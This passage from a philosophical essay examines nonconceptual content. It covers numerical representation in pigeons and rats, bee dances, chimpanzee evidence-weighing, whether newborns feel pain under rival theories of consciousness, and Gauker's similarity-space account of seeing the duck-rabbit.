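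Whether such a system can tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. The six-month-olds in Xu and Spelke's study could tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. In 1983 Warren Meck and Russell Church trained rats to press one lever after two sounds and another after eight. The rats treated four sounds as the midpoint, although five is halfway between two and eight, because four is twice two and eight is twice four.

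Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that these states violate the Generality Constraint. His argument applies to a pigeon, for example, as follows:

1. The pigeon can represent 9 as less than 18, and 10 as less than 20.
2. If it did so by combining concepts of these numbers with a concept of being less, it could also combine them to represent 9 as less than 10.
3. It can't, because the ratio of 9 to 10 is too close to one.
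4. So it does not represent these numbers by means of concepts.

The argument doesn't depend on a demanding standard such as giving reasons in words. The pigeon would also have some use for the task, so nobody can object that pigeons have no interest in the thought they lack.

The third step is less simple than it looks. In a common model of the system, each number n produces a signal that varies around n with a standard deviation of w × n, where w measures how imprecise the creature is. Its chance of correctly judging that a is less than b is then

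Φ((b − a) / (w√(a² + b²))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If w is 0.25, the creature will be right about 96 per cent of the time for 9 and 18, and equally often for 10 and 20. For 9 and 10 it will be right about 62 per cent of the time, which is poor but better than guessing. In this model it never simply fails to compare two numbers. It always reaches a verdict, and the verdict becomes less reliable as the numbers get closer.

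Beck could use larger numbers. With the same value of w, the creature can compare 99 with 198 and 100 with 200 as well as before, but its verdicts on 99 and 100 will be right only about 51 per cent of the time. He could add that a person who can't finish a thought because of tiredness or a bad memory still has the concepts for it, whereas the pigeon's limit comes from the way its brain represents number. This is a good reply if a verdict only slightly better than chance doesn't count as representing one number as less than another. A critic may say that the pigeon has the thought but usually can't tell whether it is true, just as a person can think that one distant mountain is higher than another without being able to see whether it is.

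*Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, one of two replies published in 2014 (the other was by Gillett), accepts that pigeons lack concepts of exact numbers but argues that they may have "numerical-ish" ones. A "centred" account would tie each such concept to a particular number, as in *about nine*. The paper prefers a "diffuse" account, on which the pigeon's states represent an amount without singling out any number. The pigeon then has no concept of nine or ten, so it is not missing a thought that combines them, and its states may satisfy the Generality Constraint after all.

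It is hard to say which concepts the pigeon does have. If it uses the same concept for 9 and 10 because it can't tell them apart, it should for the same reason use that concept for 10 and 11, 11 and 12, and so on up to 18. But it can tell 9 from 18. The same problem arose for "that shade", which seemed to extend along a series of colours each of which looked just like the next. The diffuse account may avoid the problem by letting the amounts overlap, but the pigeon's concepts then become hard to count, and it is less clear what recombining them would involve.

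Researchers also disagree about what the system represents. More dots usually cover a larger area, and some critics think animals respond to the area. When Feigenson and her colleagues used crackers of different sizes, the infants chose by the total amount of cracker. Burge has suggested that the system represents magnitudes in general and not numbers. Clarke and Beck defend the orthodox view that it represents numbers, and propose that these include fractions as well as whole numbers. Beck's argument about recombination would still hold on most of these views, because whatever the system represents, it distinguishes values by their ratio.

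If Beck is right, nonconceptual states also occur outside perception. A rat that compares the sounds it has just heard with a number it learned in training is using memory to make a decision. Beck has since argued that the border Block describes separates propositional thought from everything below it, including perception, rather than separating perception from all cognition. Analog magnitudes could then be cognitive and still fall below the border, and an animal could compare, remember and choose between amounts without classifying anything under a concept.

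### Bees and a weaker constraint

Peter Carruthers argued in 2009 that even insects have concepts. When a honeybee has found food, it performs a dance whose angle shows the food's direction relative to the sun and whose duration shows its distance. Bees also dance about water, pollen and possible nest sites. A bee can therefore register that there is nectar 200 metres to the north, water in the same place, or nectar somewhere else, so it seems to combine separable parts in new ways.

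Bees can't combine everything they represent in this way, so they fail the Generality Constraint as Evans stated it. Carruthers thinks the constraint is too strong. He proposes that to have the concepts in the thought that a is F, a creature need only be able to combine each of them with *some* others. A bee that can think of nectar in several places, and of several things in one place, meets that condition.

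In 2008 Margaret Wray and colleagues found that bees followed dances for places on a lake as readily as dances for places on land. They were repeating, with better controls, an experiment from the 1980s in which James Gould reported that bees ignored a dance directing them to food in the middle of a lake. Gould's result had seemed to be evidence that bees also check whether the location a dance indicates is plausible.

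The lenient condition requires more than telling Fs from other things, and it fits the idea that concepts are reusable. But it may not preserve what made Evans's constraint interesting. He wanted to describe a thinker who can understand a new property and immediately consider whether anything it knows of has that property. A bee that can only pair places and goods from a fixed set may lack this ability.

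### Perceiving space without any concepts

If bees have concepts, they are not examples of creatures that perceive without them. Peacocke called the claim that such creatures are possible the *Autonomy Thesis*. He first rejected it and later accepted it. His early argument against it, that such creatures would need a concept of themselves, has a Kantian background. It starts from the idea that perceiving things as in space requires at least a minimally objective grasp of one's surroundings.

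Bermúdez accepted this demand but thought a creature could meet it without a concept of itself, because vision already carries information about the perceiver. As an animal moves forward, what lies ahead expands in its visual field, and what it can see depends on where it is. He calls the result a nonconceptual point of view. The psychologist Richard Morris's water maze illustrates this. In 1981 he trained rats to find a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool of cloudy water, and they could then swim to it from new starting points. Such a rat recognises the same place from a new side and takes account of where it is starting from, and it does not seem to need the concept *I* to do so.

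Kristina Musholt has since gone further than Bermúdez. She thinks that this kind of perception doesn't represent the perceiver at all, because the perceiver's position is built into how the surroundings appear, as a photograph shows a scene from the camera's position without showing the camera.

Peacocke had a view of what creatures without concepts must lack even before he accepted the Autonomy Thesis. He agrees with McDowell that they can't conceive of the world *as* objective, although their perceptions may be accurate or inaccurate about an objective world. Suppose that an animal can accept that three trees stand in a line only by seeing it, remembering seeing it, or working it out from its mental map. A child with the concept of a straight line also relies mainly on looking, but can lay a stick along three toys to check, and would accept other tests on learning of them. The child treats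 being in a line as a fact that one could discover in any number of ways.

Peacocke applies the same idea to the self. A creature that learns about itself only through perception, memory and its mental map may represent itself as being in front of a lake, but it can't make sense of the thought that it rolled over four times while asleep. He suggests that this is why perception can't consist of concepts, which involve a grasp of objectivity that the simplest perceptions don't need.

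### Chimpanzees and evidence

This account distinguishes conceptual from nonconceptual creatures by how they treat evidence, and McDowell draws a similar distinction. He allows that a dog that runs from danger is responding to a reason, but he thinks only a creature with concepts can step back from the inclination to run and ask whether the danger is a sufficient reason to do so.

Donald Davidson set an even stricter requirement, arguing that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, and that this concept requires language. Roskies replies that the argument depends on an ambiguity about what having the concept involves. If it involves very little, it doesn't require language. If it involves a lot, there is no reason to think that every believer must have the concept.

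Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, takes a position between these extremes. She thinks animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", having reasons for action in particular contexts without the general conceptual abilities needed to use those reasons elsewhere. In 1995 Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson reported an example of such a limit. They let chimpanzees point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish away and left the chimpanzee with the other. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount. But when the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals the chimpanzees had learned, the chimpanzees pointed to the smaller number and so got more. Apparently they could act on the rule when shown symbols but not when shown food.

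A newer experiment bears more directly on McDowell's requirement. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported in *Science* how chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda looked for food hidden in one of two boxes. The chimpanzees got a clue pointing to one box, made a choice, and then got a clue pointing to the other. Some clues were weak, such as a rattle from inside a box, and others were strong, such as a view of the food through a window. The chimpanzees tended to change their minds when the second clue was stronger than the first and to keep their choice when it was weaker. They also took it into account when the experimenters undermined an earlier clue, for example by showing that a stone had made the rattling. Schleihauf and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence reflectively.

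The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that animals merely follow their latest impression. The undermining clue matters most, because it removes a reason for thinking that the food is in a certain box without directly indicating where the food is. The chimpanzees also treated sights and sounds as evidence about the same fact, which is a step towards the open-endedness that Peacocke looks for. But these are only two familiar senses, and the experiment doesn't show that a chimpanzee would accept an entirely new kind of test. It also doesn't show that the animals think of the clues *as* reasons. Each clue might raise or lower how strongly a chimpanzee expects food in a box, and the chimpanzee would then choose the box where it expects food more strongly. Even if the chimpanzees monitor their own states, Carruthers has argued that some such monitoring is nonconceptual, as when an animal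 weighs how much effort a reward is worth.

Some philosophers sympathetic to McDowell would place the chimpanzees in the space of reasons. *Perception and Animal Minds* defends a minimal conceptualism on which certain animals can take part in that space even though they can't justify what they believe or do. Nagase (2026) holds in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility* that an ability is conceptual if whoever has it can improve it by using the connections between features of a situation. On this view, abilities can be conceptual to different degrees and conceptual abilities are not unique to humans, though language lets people connect their abilities far more widely.

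This version of conceptualism avoids the hard line, because a chimpanzee and a person could see the same box in the same way, both using concepts. The chimpanzee would then no longer be a perceiver without concepts. The continuity argument would have to rely on simpler animals and very young infants, and it is harder to find out how the world looks to them.

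## Pain in a newborn, and whether conscious experience needs concepts

When a nurse pricks a newborn's heel to take a blood sample, the baby pulls its foot away and usually cries. A newborn is more likely than a chimpanzee to perceive without concepts, but its experience is harder to study. One claim about the baby is that its nervous system represents damage to the heel without concepts. Another is that the baby consciously feels pain, so that there is something it is like to be that baby at that moment. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

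Scientists call the detection of harmful stimuli *nociception*, and define pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience. Gennaro reports in *Consciousness*, a 2018 encyclopedia chapter on animals, that even leeches and snails have neurons specialised for nociception, and that such neurons still work in an animal with a severed spinal cord. So pulling a foot away from a needle is weak evidence of pain.

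Evans seems to hold that perceptual information is unconscious until concepts are applied to it. On that view, a newborn with no concepts would register the damage without feeling anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that he is not always clear whether nonconceptual content belongs to the person or only to systems in the brain. His view would require the baby to have some concepts to feel pain, but no special kind of concept, whereas some theories of consciousness require a concept of one's own mental states.

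### Thinking that one is in pain

David Rosenthal and Gennaro defend *higher-order thought* theories, on which a mental state is conscious because its subject has a thought about it. The argument that such theories require concepts goes as follows:

1. A mental state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it.
2. This awareness consists in a thought to the effect that one is in that state.
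3. Thoughts are made up of concepts, so this thought requires a concept of the state.
4. So a creature with no concepts of mental states has no conscious states.

Gennaro supports the first premise by pointing out that people are unaware of their subliminal perceptions, which are unconscious. The higher-order thought is itself normally unconscious, so the theory doesn't need an endless series of thoughts about thoughts. William Lycan rejects the second premise and holds that people perceive their own mental states by a kind of inner sense, which need not involve concepts.

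Block doubts that the first premise, that a conscious state is one we are conscious of, is very informative. It may be true only in the sense that a song is something we sing, which doesn't explain what singing is. One could also say that the baby is aware of its heel and not of any mental state.

Peter Carruthers used to hold a version of the theory on which a conscious state need only be *available* to a faculty for thinking about experiences. In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, he argues for it from Milner and Goodale's two visual systems, which both represent the world in fine detail, though only one produces conscious experiences. A first-order theorist can say that only this system's outputs are available for forming beliefs and plans, but Carruthers asks why that should make them feel like anything. He suggests that they are also available to a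 faculty that can think about them. A perception of green then represents *seeming green* as well as green, and this second content gives it a subjective feel.

This may not answer his own question. If availability to the faculty for beliefs doesn't explain why a state feels like something, availability to another faculty may not either.

On this theory, only creatures that can think about experiences have conscious ones. In experiments by Daniel Povinelli, chimpanzees begged for food as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. Carruthers inferred that chimpanzees probably can't think about seeing, and that if they can't, probably no nonhuman animals are conscious in this sense. By the same reasoning, human infants wouldn't have conscious experiences until they could think about experiences.

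Carruthers accepts that this conflicts with common sense, but thinks common sense is subject to an illusion. When we imagine an animal's perception from the inside, whatever we imagine has the features of our own conscious experience. He also denies that animals' behaviour shows that they are conscious. A person and a monkey may both choose a red fruit because they see that it is red, believe that red fruit is ripe and want ripe fruit. The person's experience also represents *seeming red*, but the choice would have been the same without this. One could say the same of the baby's foot. If Carruthers is right, though, such behaviour can't show that the baby feels nothing either.

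Carruthers later gave up this theory. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) he identifies conscious experience in people with nonconceptual content that the brain makes available to many of its systems at once. He no longer says that animals lack conscious experience, but argues that there is often no fact of the matter about whether they have it, because their minds resemble ours in some of the relevant ways and not in others, and nothing settles how much resemblance is enough. This reasoning seems to apply to newborns as well.

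### How simple the concepts could be

Gennaro keeps the higher-order theory but denies that it excludes most animals or infants from conscious experience. He thinks the thoughts it requires may be much less sophisticated than the formula "I am in mental state M" suggests. A baby might need only a crude concept of hurting and a crude sense of its own body.

He supports this with experiments on animals. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and how long ago. If another bird saw them hide it, many return alone and move it. When a human competitor is looking away, monkeys prefer to steal grapes from a silent container rather than a noisy one. A dolphin was trained to press one of two paddles to show whether two tones matched. A third paddle brought a better result than a wrong answer but a worse one than a right answer, and the dolphin chose it when the tones were hard to tell apart,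 much as people do.

Gennaro concludes that the dolphin knows it is uncertain. Carruthers replies that such experiments don't require us to attribute thoughts about mental states to the animal, since it may be responding to the tones and rewards. Gennaro thinks his own explanation is often simpler, but even if he is right about dolphins and jays, newborns do nothing comparable.

Gennaro could lower the requirement so that newborns meet it. But if a baby has the concept of hurting just because it reacts differently when something hurts, he is using the most lenient standard for concepts, which requires only telling Fs from other things. The higher-order theory would then differ little from one that requires no concepts. If the concept has to be reusable in thought, we have no evidence that a newborn has it. Gennaro's reply shows that higher-order theories can allow for conscious infants, but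 not that newborns are conscious.

### Tye's theory of conscious content

In the 1990s, Michael Tye defined an experience as a state with nonconceptual content that is *poised* to affect beliefs and desires. On his theory, pain represents damage in some part of the body, and it can do this in a creature with no concept of damage, pain or itself.

This removes one obstacle to saying that newborns feel pain, but Tye still requires that the content be able to affect a system that forms beliefs or desires. If every belief requires concepts, as Byrne holds, then on Tye's theory a creature without concepts would feel nothing unless desires are enough. A newborn that wants the pricking to stop might meet Tye's requirement even if it can't think about the pricking.

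In a 2016 book on animals, Tye argues that we may infer pain from behaviour like our own unless we have a reason not to. He doesn't think the lack of a neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, is always such a reason, since some children who develop without one still seem to be conscious. The inference is weaker for newborns than for older infants, because much of a newborn's behaviour could be reflex.

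### Block's argument from infants' colours

Block argues that infants already show higher-order theories to be false. His argument also applies to *global workspace* theory, on which signals from the senses compete and the winner becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to the systems for reasoning, reporting and deciding. He relies on the evidence that infants see colours before they have concepts of them:

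1. Between about six and eleven months, infants consciously see colours.
2. They do not normally have concepts of colours.
3. On higher-order thought theories, consciously seeing red requires a thought that one is seeing red, which contains the concept *red*.
4. On global workspace theory, the systems for reasoning must take up what the infant sees, which also requires concepts.
5. So neither theory is true.

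Block's opponents can most easily deny his first premise, for which he admits there is no direct evidence. His indirect evidence is that infants get bored with a colour and would rather look at their feet. He knows of no reported case in which anyone lost interest in something they perceived unconsciously. But sea slugs also respond less and less to a repeated touch, and few people would infer that they are bored. Block could reply that infants choose where to look, whereas the slug's response is a reflex.

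Green's objections to the infant experiments threaten the second premise, because they leave it possible that infants have colour concepts and seldom use them.

Hakwan Lau's version of the higher-order theory avoids the third premise. He holds that the higher-order state only points to a perception and indicates how reliable it is, so it doesn't contain the concept *red*. Block answers that infants who don't notice colours are unlikely to have pointers to their colour perceptions. This reply seems weak, because the pointer might work automatically, and the infants in Kaldy and Blaser's experiment did notice a colour change.

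Defenders of global workspace theory can reject the fourth premise. Carruthers argued in 2017 that rich perceptions are available for thought even when working memory holds only a few of them. Shanahan and Baars had made a similar point in *Global Workspace Theory Emerges Unscathed*, where they objected that Block's earlier argument from overflow confused the workspace with working memory. If the brain can broadcast a nonconceptual picture of the scene, an infant's perceptions of colour might be in the workspace before the infant can reason about them.

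Block replies that availability must mean more than this. An infant could reason about colours after training, but that doesn't make its present perceptions available for reasoning. He also objects that people can recognise perhaps a hundred shades but see about a million, so a workspace that holds only concepts would leave out most of what they see. This is a good objection to a purely conceptual workspace, but not to the version Carruthers later adopted.

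Block has another argument against the view that higher-order thoughts make perceptions conscious, and it doesn't depend on infants. Suppose someone consciously perceives one shade of red, unconsciously perceives another, and thinks "I am seeing red". The thought fits both perceptions equally well, so it can't explain why only one of them is conscious. If a theorist replies that the thought is about whichever perception caused it, then a thought about a smell might by accident make a perception of crimson conscious.

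A person can also have the thought without the perception. Rosenthal accepts that it would then seem to them exactly as if they were in the state. The thought alone therefore determines what the person experiences, and a newborn that can't think it is in pain would feel nothing, however much activity the needle produced in its brain.

Lau and Richard Brown offer evidence for such a view from people who have vivid visual hallucinations despite damage to the primary visual cortex. They think the remaining visual activity is too weak to explain the experience. Block answers that the damage was only partial and that other visual areas could produce the hallucinations.

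If Block's argument succeeds, it removes one reason for denying that newborns feel pain, but it does not show that they do. Workspace theorists may find newborn pain easier to accept than colour experience in infants, because a painful prick interrupts whatever else the baby is doing.

### What happens in a newborn's brain

Doctors once acted on the view that newborns don't feel pain. During the 1980s, they routinely operated on infants with drugs that stopped them from moving but without adequate pain relief. Passos-Ferreira writes in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* that newborn boys were also circumcised without anaesthetic for many years, partly because people thought their brains were too immature for pain.

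In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (2015), Goksan, Hartley and colleagues scanned ten adults and ten healthy babies less than a week old while pressing a blunt pin against one foot. The greatest force on the babies was 128 millinewtons, about the weight of 13 grams. Of the 20 brain regions that responded in the adults, 18 also responded in the babies. These included the anterior cingulate cortex, whose activity in adults tracks how unpleasant a pain is. The two exceptions were the amygdala, which plays a role in fear, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate what is happening. At 128 millinewtons, 14 per cent of the babies' brain volume was active, compared with less than 1 per cent of the adults'.

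Goksan and colleagues concluded that newborn pain probably resembles adult pain, though perhaps without all of its unpleasant qualities. They admitted that inferences about anyone's subjective experience from such data are highly speculative. Researchers use *reverse inference* when they conclude that a baby is in pain because a brain region that is active when adults say they are in pain is also active in the baby. This is risky because most regions are also active when people are not in pain.

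A later study, *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, 2020), reduced this risk by using patterns of activity across the whole brain. The researchers tested 37 newborns in two groups with the same sort of pinprick. One pattern, which predicts how intense adults say a pain is and does not appear when they feel rejected or watch somebody else in pain, appeared in both groups of babies and grew stronger with the force of the pinprick. A second pattern, which reflects how expectation, motivation and context affect how much a pain hurts, appeared in nine of ten adults but not in the babies.

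This is better evidence, but researchers developed both patterns from adults' reports. An adult who reports pain has both the first pattern and the ability to think about the pain. If higher-order theories are right, the pattern may be only the part of pain that is unconscious without such thoughts. The scans show that newborns process a pinprick much as adults do, but they can't by themselves show whether that processing is enough for newborns to feel pain.

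Behaviour is no better a guide. Some babies score high on clinical pain scales during a nappy change. The pinpricks in Duff's study produced no visible distress, although adults called them mildly painful. Sugar solution lowers babies' pain scores after a medical procedure but does not reduce the brain's response to the procedure, so it may calm the baby without relieving the pain.

*Differential maturation of the brain networks* (Jones, Batalle and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 372 infants and 98 adults, all taken at rest with no painful stimulus. The infants were at most two weeks old, and many were born preterm. Connections among regions that register a pain's location and strength reached adult levels at 34 to 36 weeks, counted from the mother's last period. Connections among regions that register its unpleasantness reached adult levels at 36 to 38 weeks. Connections among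 regions that appraise the pain were still immature at full term, especially in the prefrontal cortex.

Jones and colleagues suggest that newborns may therefore have no conscious awareness of a harmful stimulus. This follows from the scans only if consciousness depends on the prefrontal cortex, which Block and others deny. The scans do suggest that a full-term baby has connections for finding a pain unpleasant before it has mature ones for thinking about it. That fits Duff's result, in which the pattern linked to expectation was missing.

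Other experiments test whether newborns are conscious of anything. In one, a baby repeatedly hears four identical tones followed by a different one, and then hears five identical tones. The last sequence is surprising only if the baby has learned the pattern of whole sequences. Newborns, and fetuses after 35 weeks, show a late brain response to this surprise, which is absent in adults who are asleep, in a coma or not attending. Passos-Ferreira thinks this makes a strong case for newborn consciousness, but she also reports contrary evidence. Dots shown around an object just after it appears can stop adults from seeing it, perhaps by disrupting feedback in the visual system. Infants under seven months are immune to the effect, so they may lack the feedback that consciousness requires according to some theories.

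Most researchers now think that newborns are conscious. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports answers from 247 people who attended two conferences on the subject. Seventy-five per cent said that newborns are conscious and 9 per cent said they are not. While 87 per cent credited newborns with emotional or other pleasant and unpleasant experience, only 24 per cent credited them with conscious thought. Most therefore seem to believe that there can be experience without conscious thought. For comparison, 92 per cent thought that some cats are conscious, 74 per cent some fish and 48 per cent some flies. About three-quarters of those invited did not reply, and a survey measures only opinion, but this one shows how few specialists now accept the conclusion Carruthers once drew.

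Some recent theories place the start of consciousness before birth. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) traces it to brainstem systems and gives the last three months of pregnancy as the most likely time. If that is right, a child is conscious well before it has anything that most philosophers would call a concept.

### Suffering that its subject cannot classify

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and that the question to ask about animals is "Can they suffer?" Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, whatever its other abilities. On this view, a newborn's pain matters morally even if the baby can't recognize it as pain. Tye's and Block's theories fit this view easily, because neither requires the ability to classify pain in order to feel it.

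On a strict higher-order theory, a newborn that can't think about its mental states doesn't consciously suffer. In 1989 Carruthers concluded that animals' pains, being unconscious, have no claim on our sympathy. He later changed his mind, while still holding a higher-order theory. In a 1999 essay he argued that the most basic harm to a mind is the frustration of its desires, which need not feel like anything. On this view, a newborn that wants a needle prick to stop is harmed in a way that matters morally, even if it feels nothing.

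Carruthers is right that a theory of consciousness doesn't by itself settle the moral question, though many people will find it hard to believe that a frustrated desire matters if nobody feels it. Since he now thinks there is often no fact about whether an animal is conscious, he needs a basis for moral concern that doesn't depend on consciousness.

It is also doubtful that classifying a pain makes it bad. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man with a stroke in the brain areas that register touch and the location of pain. When they applied a painful laser to his hand, he could not say what kind of sensation it was or exactly where it was, but he found it clearly unpleasant and wanted to avoid it. The case suggests that a sensation can be bad for someone who can't recognise it as pain. It doesn't settle what a creature without concepts could feel, because the man still had the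 concept of something unpleasant.

Concepts may have other effects on how bad a pain is. An adult can dread an injection beforehand, which a newborn presumably can't, but an adult also knows that it will soon be over. The missing pattern in Duff's study is therefore no reason to assume that newborns suffer less.

Untreated pain in newborns may have lasting effects, so doctors need not wait for a theory of consciousness before treating it. In 1997 Anna Taddio and colleagues compared how 87 baby boys reacted to routine vaccinations at four or six months. Boys circumcised without pain relief reacted most strongly, those given an anaesthetic cream for the operation reacted less, and uncircumcised boys reacted least. The needle may have revived some trace of the earlier operation, or the operation may have made the boys' nervous systems more sensitive to any injury. Neither explanation requires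 a baby to have classified the two events as painful.

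## Seeing the duck-rabbit as a duck without the concept of a duck

Past experience can also affect how things look, and philosophers disagree about whether it does so by way of concepts. Their usual example is the duck-rabbit, a simple drawing of an animal's head that Ludwig Wittgenstein made famous in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Two long, thin shapes stick out from one side of the head. They can look like the bill of a duck facing one way or the ears of a rabbit facing the other way. Philosophers call this *seeing-as*. It seems to show that experience contains concepts:

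1. When the viewer switches from the duck to the rabbit, the lines stay the same and appear in the same places.
2. But the drawing looks different.
3. The obvious explanation is that the viewer's experience first contains the concept *duck* and then contains the concept *rabbit* instead.

Some philosophers conclude that all seeing applies concepts to things, and that the duck-rabbit makes this easy to notice. Learning seems to support this view. Someone who can't tell a beech leaf from an elm leaf may learn to tell them apart at a glance, perhaps because the concept *beech leaf* has become part of what they see. The duck-rabbit would also fit weak conceptualism, because *duck* is a category rather than an exact shade.

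The strength of the third step depends on how weak the rival explanations are. In *Ambiguous Figures and the Content of Experience*, Macpherson argues that we can explain such switches without appealing to conceptual content or judgements. But she thinks some ambiguous figures, including the square that can look like a diamond, are also a problem for the view that nonconceptual content alone explains how things look to us.

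### Which concepts an experience would contain

The philosopher Christopher Gauker has developed the most detailed alternative. In *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* (2017), he begins by asking which concepts an experience is supposed to contain. Someone looking at a wooden Windsor armchair might be seeing that it is a chair, a Windsor chair, or a wooden piece of furniture. Gauker finds no reason to choose one over the others. A conceptualist might say that the content is unconscious, but many conceptualists also hold that experience justifies beliefs. They would then have to accept justifications that people can neither state nor reflect on. Gauker also can't imagine an experiment that would identify the right concept.

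Mandelbaum's basic-level concepts might provide an answer, since they would include *chair* but not *furniture* or *Windsor chair*. But Block objected that people may apply such concepts only after seeing the thing.

Gauker rejects the suggestion that an experience contains only concepts of exact shapes and shades, arguing that experience is not that specific. If we cut a blue slab in half, moved the top half forward and trimmed its sides, the two pieces could look just like the whole slab from a certain angle. Two different browns can also look the same if one is on a red background and the other on a blue one. Gauker sees no reason to say that the experience represents one of the two shapes, or one of the two browns, rather than the other.

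Matthen, in *Comments on Gauker's Word and Image*, answers that we can always coin a word for what we see. If a piece of paper looks red but the lighting leaves its exact shade unclear, we could stipulate that "schmed" means the whole range of possible shades, which would give the word the right level of generality. This shows that people can name a range of shades, but not that their experience was already sorting shades into those inside and outside that range. Gauker admits that he has not refuted the conceptualist. He wants only to raise enough doubt to make room for another theory.

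### A perception as a mark in a space

On Gauker's theory, one part of seeing represents how surfaces and objects are arranged around the viewer. Another represents how alike things are, and he describes it using two spaces.

*Objective quality space* has a dimension for each physical way in which things differ that perceivers are sensitive to. These include colour, size, the many aspects of shape, and less obvious qualities such as how jerkily something moves. A squirrel moves more jerkily than a cat, so it is further along that dimension. Every object has a location in this space, and objects that are closer together are more alike.

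The perceiver's *perceptual similarity space* has corresponding dimensions. Gauker models the perception of an object as a *mark* in this space. The closer two marks are, the more alike the objects seem.

Each mark corresponds to the point in objective quality space where the object would have to be if it had caused the mark in the way that is biologically normal for the perceiver's species. The closer the object is to that point, the more accurate the perception. If an orange ball under a tinted lamp causes the mark that a red ball normally causes, the perception is inaccurate by the distance between orange and red. None of this depends on whether the perceiver has the concept *red* or *ball*.

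Gauker compares a mark to the reading on a thermometer, which indicates the temperature of a room but doesn't refer to the room or classify it. Crane made a similar comparison when discussing the waterfall illusion, and both comparisons have the same weakness, because a thermometer has no experiences.

Researchers could in principle test the theory by asking people whether one thing is more like a second than a third, or by measuring how much seeing one thing helps them find another. They could then calculate a space whose distances fit the results. Gauker admits that this might fail, because different methods might give different spaces or every new object might require a new dimension. Fleming and Shea (2024) describe more encouraging recent findings, which suggest that the similarity between patterns of activity in a person's brain can explain how alike experiences seem to that person.

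### Ducks, rabbits and two unnamed solids

A drawing as simple as the duck-rabbit leaves some choice about where to put its mark. According to Gauker, seeing it as a duck consists in putting the mark closer to those left by ducks than to those left by rabbits. On his view, the position of the mark doesn't cause some further experience of a duck. The viewer must have seen ducks or pictures of them, but need not think of them as ducks. A viewer who has the concept can go on to judge "that's a duck", but Gauker counts this as a further step.

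One difficulty is that a mark is supposed to measure the qualities of the thing seen, so if the mark moves, the drawing should seem to change in some quality, and one position should be more accurate than the other. But neither way of seeing the duck-rabbit is a mistake. Gauker could perhaps answer that the marks differ only in qualities that the drawing leaves open, such as which way the head faces.

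A conceptualist may also object that nobody could put the mark nearer to the ducks without using the concept *duck*. Gauker replies with a test that readers can try on themselves. He shows them drawings of two solid objects, a box with a hole through it that is wider at one end and a tube sticking out of a rectangular base. He assumes that readers have no concept of either kind of object. To check this, he asks whether the second kind includes similar objects, such as one whose tube comes out of the back or one with a rectangular or squat tube. Readers can decide, but they had not already decided when they first saw the drawing. Gauker then shows them an ambiguous drawing that they can see as either the box or the tube on its base. If they can do this without concepts of the two kinds, seeing-as doesn't require such concepts.

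Readers could still be using other concepts, such as *hole* and *tube*. Gauker thinks people put together descriptions like "a tube coming out of a base" only when they need to tell someone else which object they mean. This is plausible, but a simpler concept, such as *hollow*, might still play a part in the switch.

The ambiguous drawing may also be too different from the duck-rabbit. When the hole turns into a tube, the surfaces seem to change their arrangement in depth, whereas the duck-rabbit can switch without such a change. Gauker assigns spatial arrangement to the part of seeing that doesn't involve the similarity space. The test is good evidence that people can see a figure in two ways without a concept of either kind of object, but weaker evidence that they do so by comparing it with things they have seen before.

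### Leaves and forged paintings

People can also come to see finer differences. Gauker suggests that a beginner's perception of a leaf is more like a blurred region than a point, because it measures the leaf's qualities imprecisely. After the beginner has seen many leaves, the marks of those leaves serve as landmarks. Each new shade of green and each smooth, lobed or serrated edge helps calibrate a dimension, so the next leaf gets a more exact position. Psychologists' exemplar models of learning also rely on stored examples.

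Gauker's best example is a student who learns to tell Jackson Pollock's drip paintings from forgeries. It is hard to define the difference in words, whether by a single feature or a list of alternative features. Gauker thinks that saying the student has acquired the concept *Jacksonpollockish* only labels the ability without explaining it.

That depends on what it takes to have a concept. By the most lenient standard, being able to tell Pollocks from forgeries is enough. If a concept has to be reusable in reasoning, the student must also be able to think, for example, that a Pollockish painting would suit a certain room, or that an early landscape by Pollock isn't Pollockish. An adult student could probably think such thoughts, but the ability to sort the paintings doesn't seem to depend on being able to think them.

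The student also relies on concepts to learn, since a teacher has to say which paintings are forgeries. Burnston (2021) argues that thought can prepare for perceptual learning in sophisticated ways, but must not influence the learning itself. The student may use the word "forgery" to pick out which paintings to compare, and comparing them may then change how they look.

### Comparing everything to the family dog

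Gauker's remaining kind of seeing-as involves one very familiar object. A family may know their dog, Fido, so well in every posture and mood that they begin to compare other things to him. Likeness to Fido sitting, to Fido running and so on may then combine into a single new dimension, on which Fido is at zero.

This changes how alike other things seem to be. Suppose that three objects, a, b and c, are each 1 unit apart. On the new dimension, a and b have the same value and c differs from them by 1 unit. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new distances are:

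* a to b: √(1² + 0²) = 1
* a to c: √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41
* b to c: √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

So a and b now seem more like each other than either seems like c, although none of the three has changed. In Gauker's example, three Korean pots may seem equally different from one another to someone unfamiliar with them, but to someone who treasures a fourth pot with a rough finish and no lid, the two that share these features may look more alike than either looks like the third.

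Adding a dimension in this way can only increase distances or leave them unchanged. A familiar object can therefore make two things look more alike only in comparison with something else. For them to look more alike than they did before, their existing differences would have to count for less.

Gauker concedes that ordinary experience shows this effect less plainly than the others. But if he is right about all three, every perception a normal adult has is a case of seeing-as, because earlier perceptions have shaped where its mark goes in the space. A baby's first visual perceptions would be an exception, because the baby's space has only its innate structure.

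### Whether concepts are regions of the space

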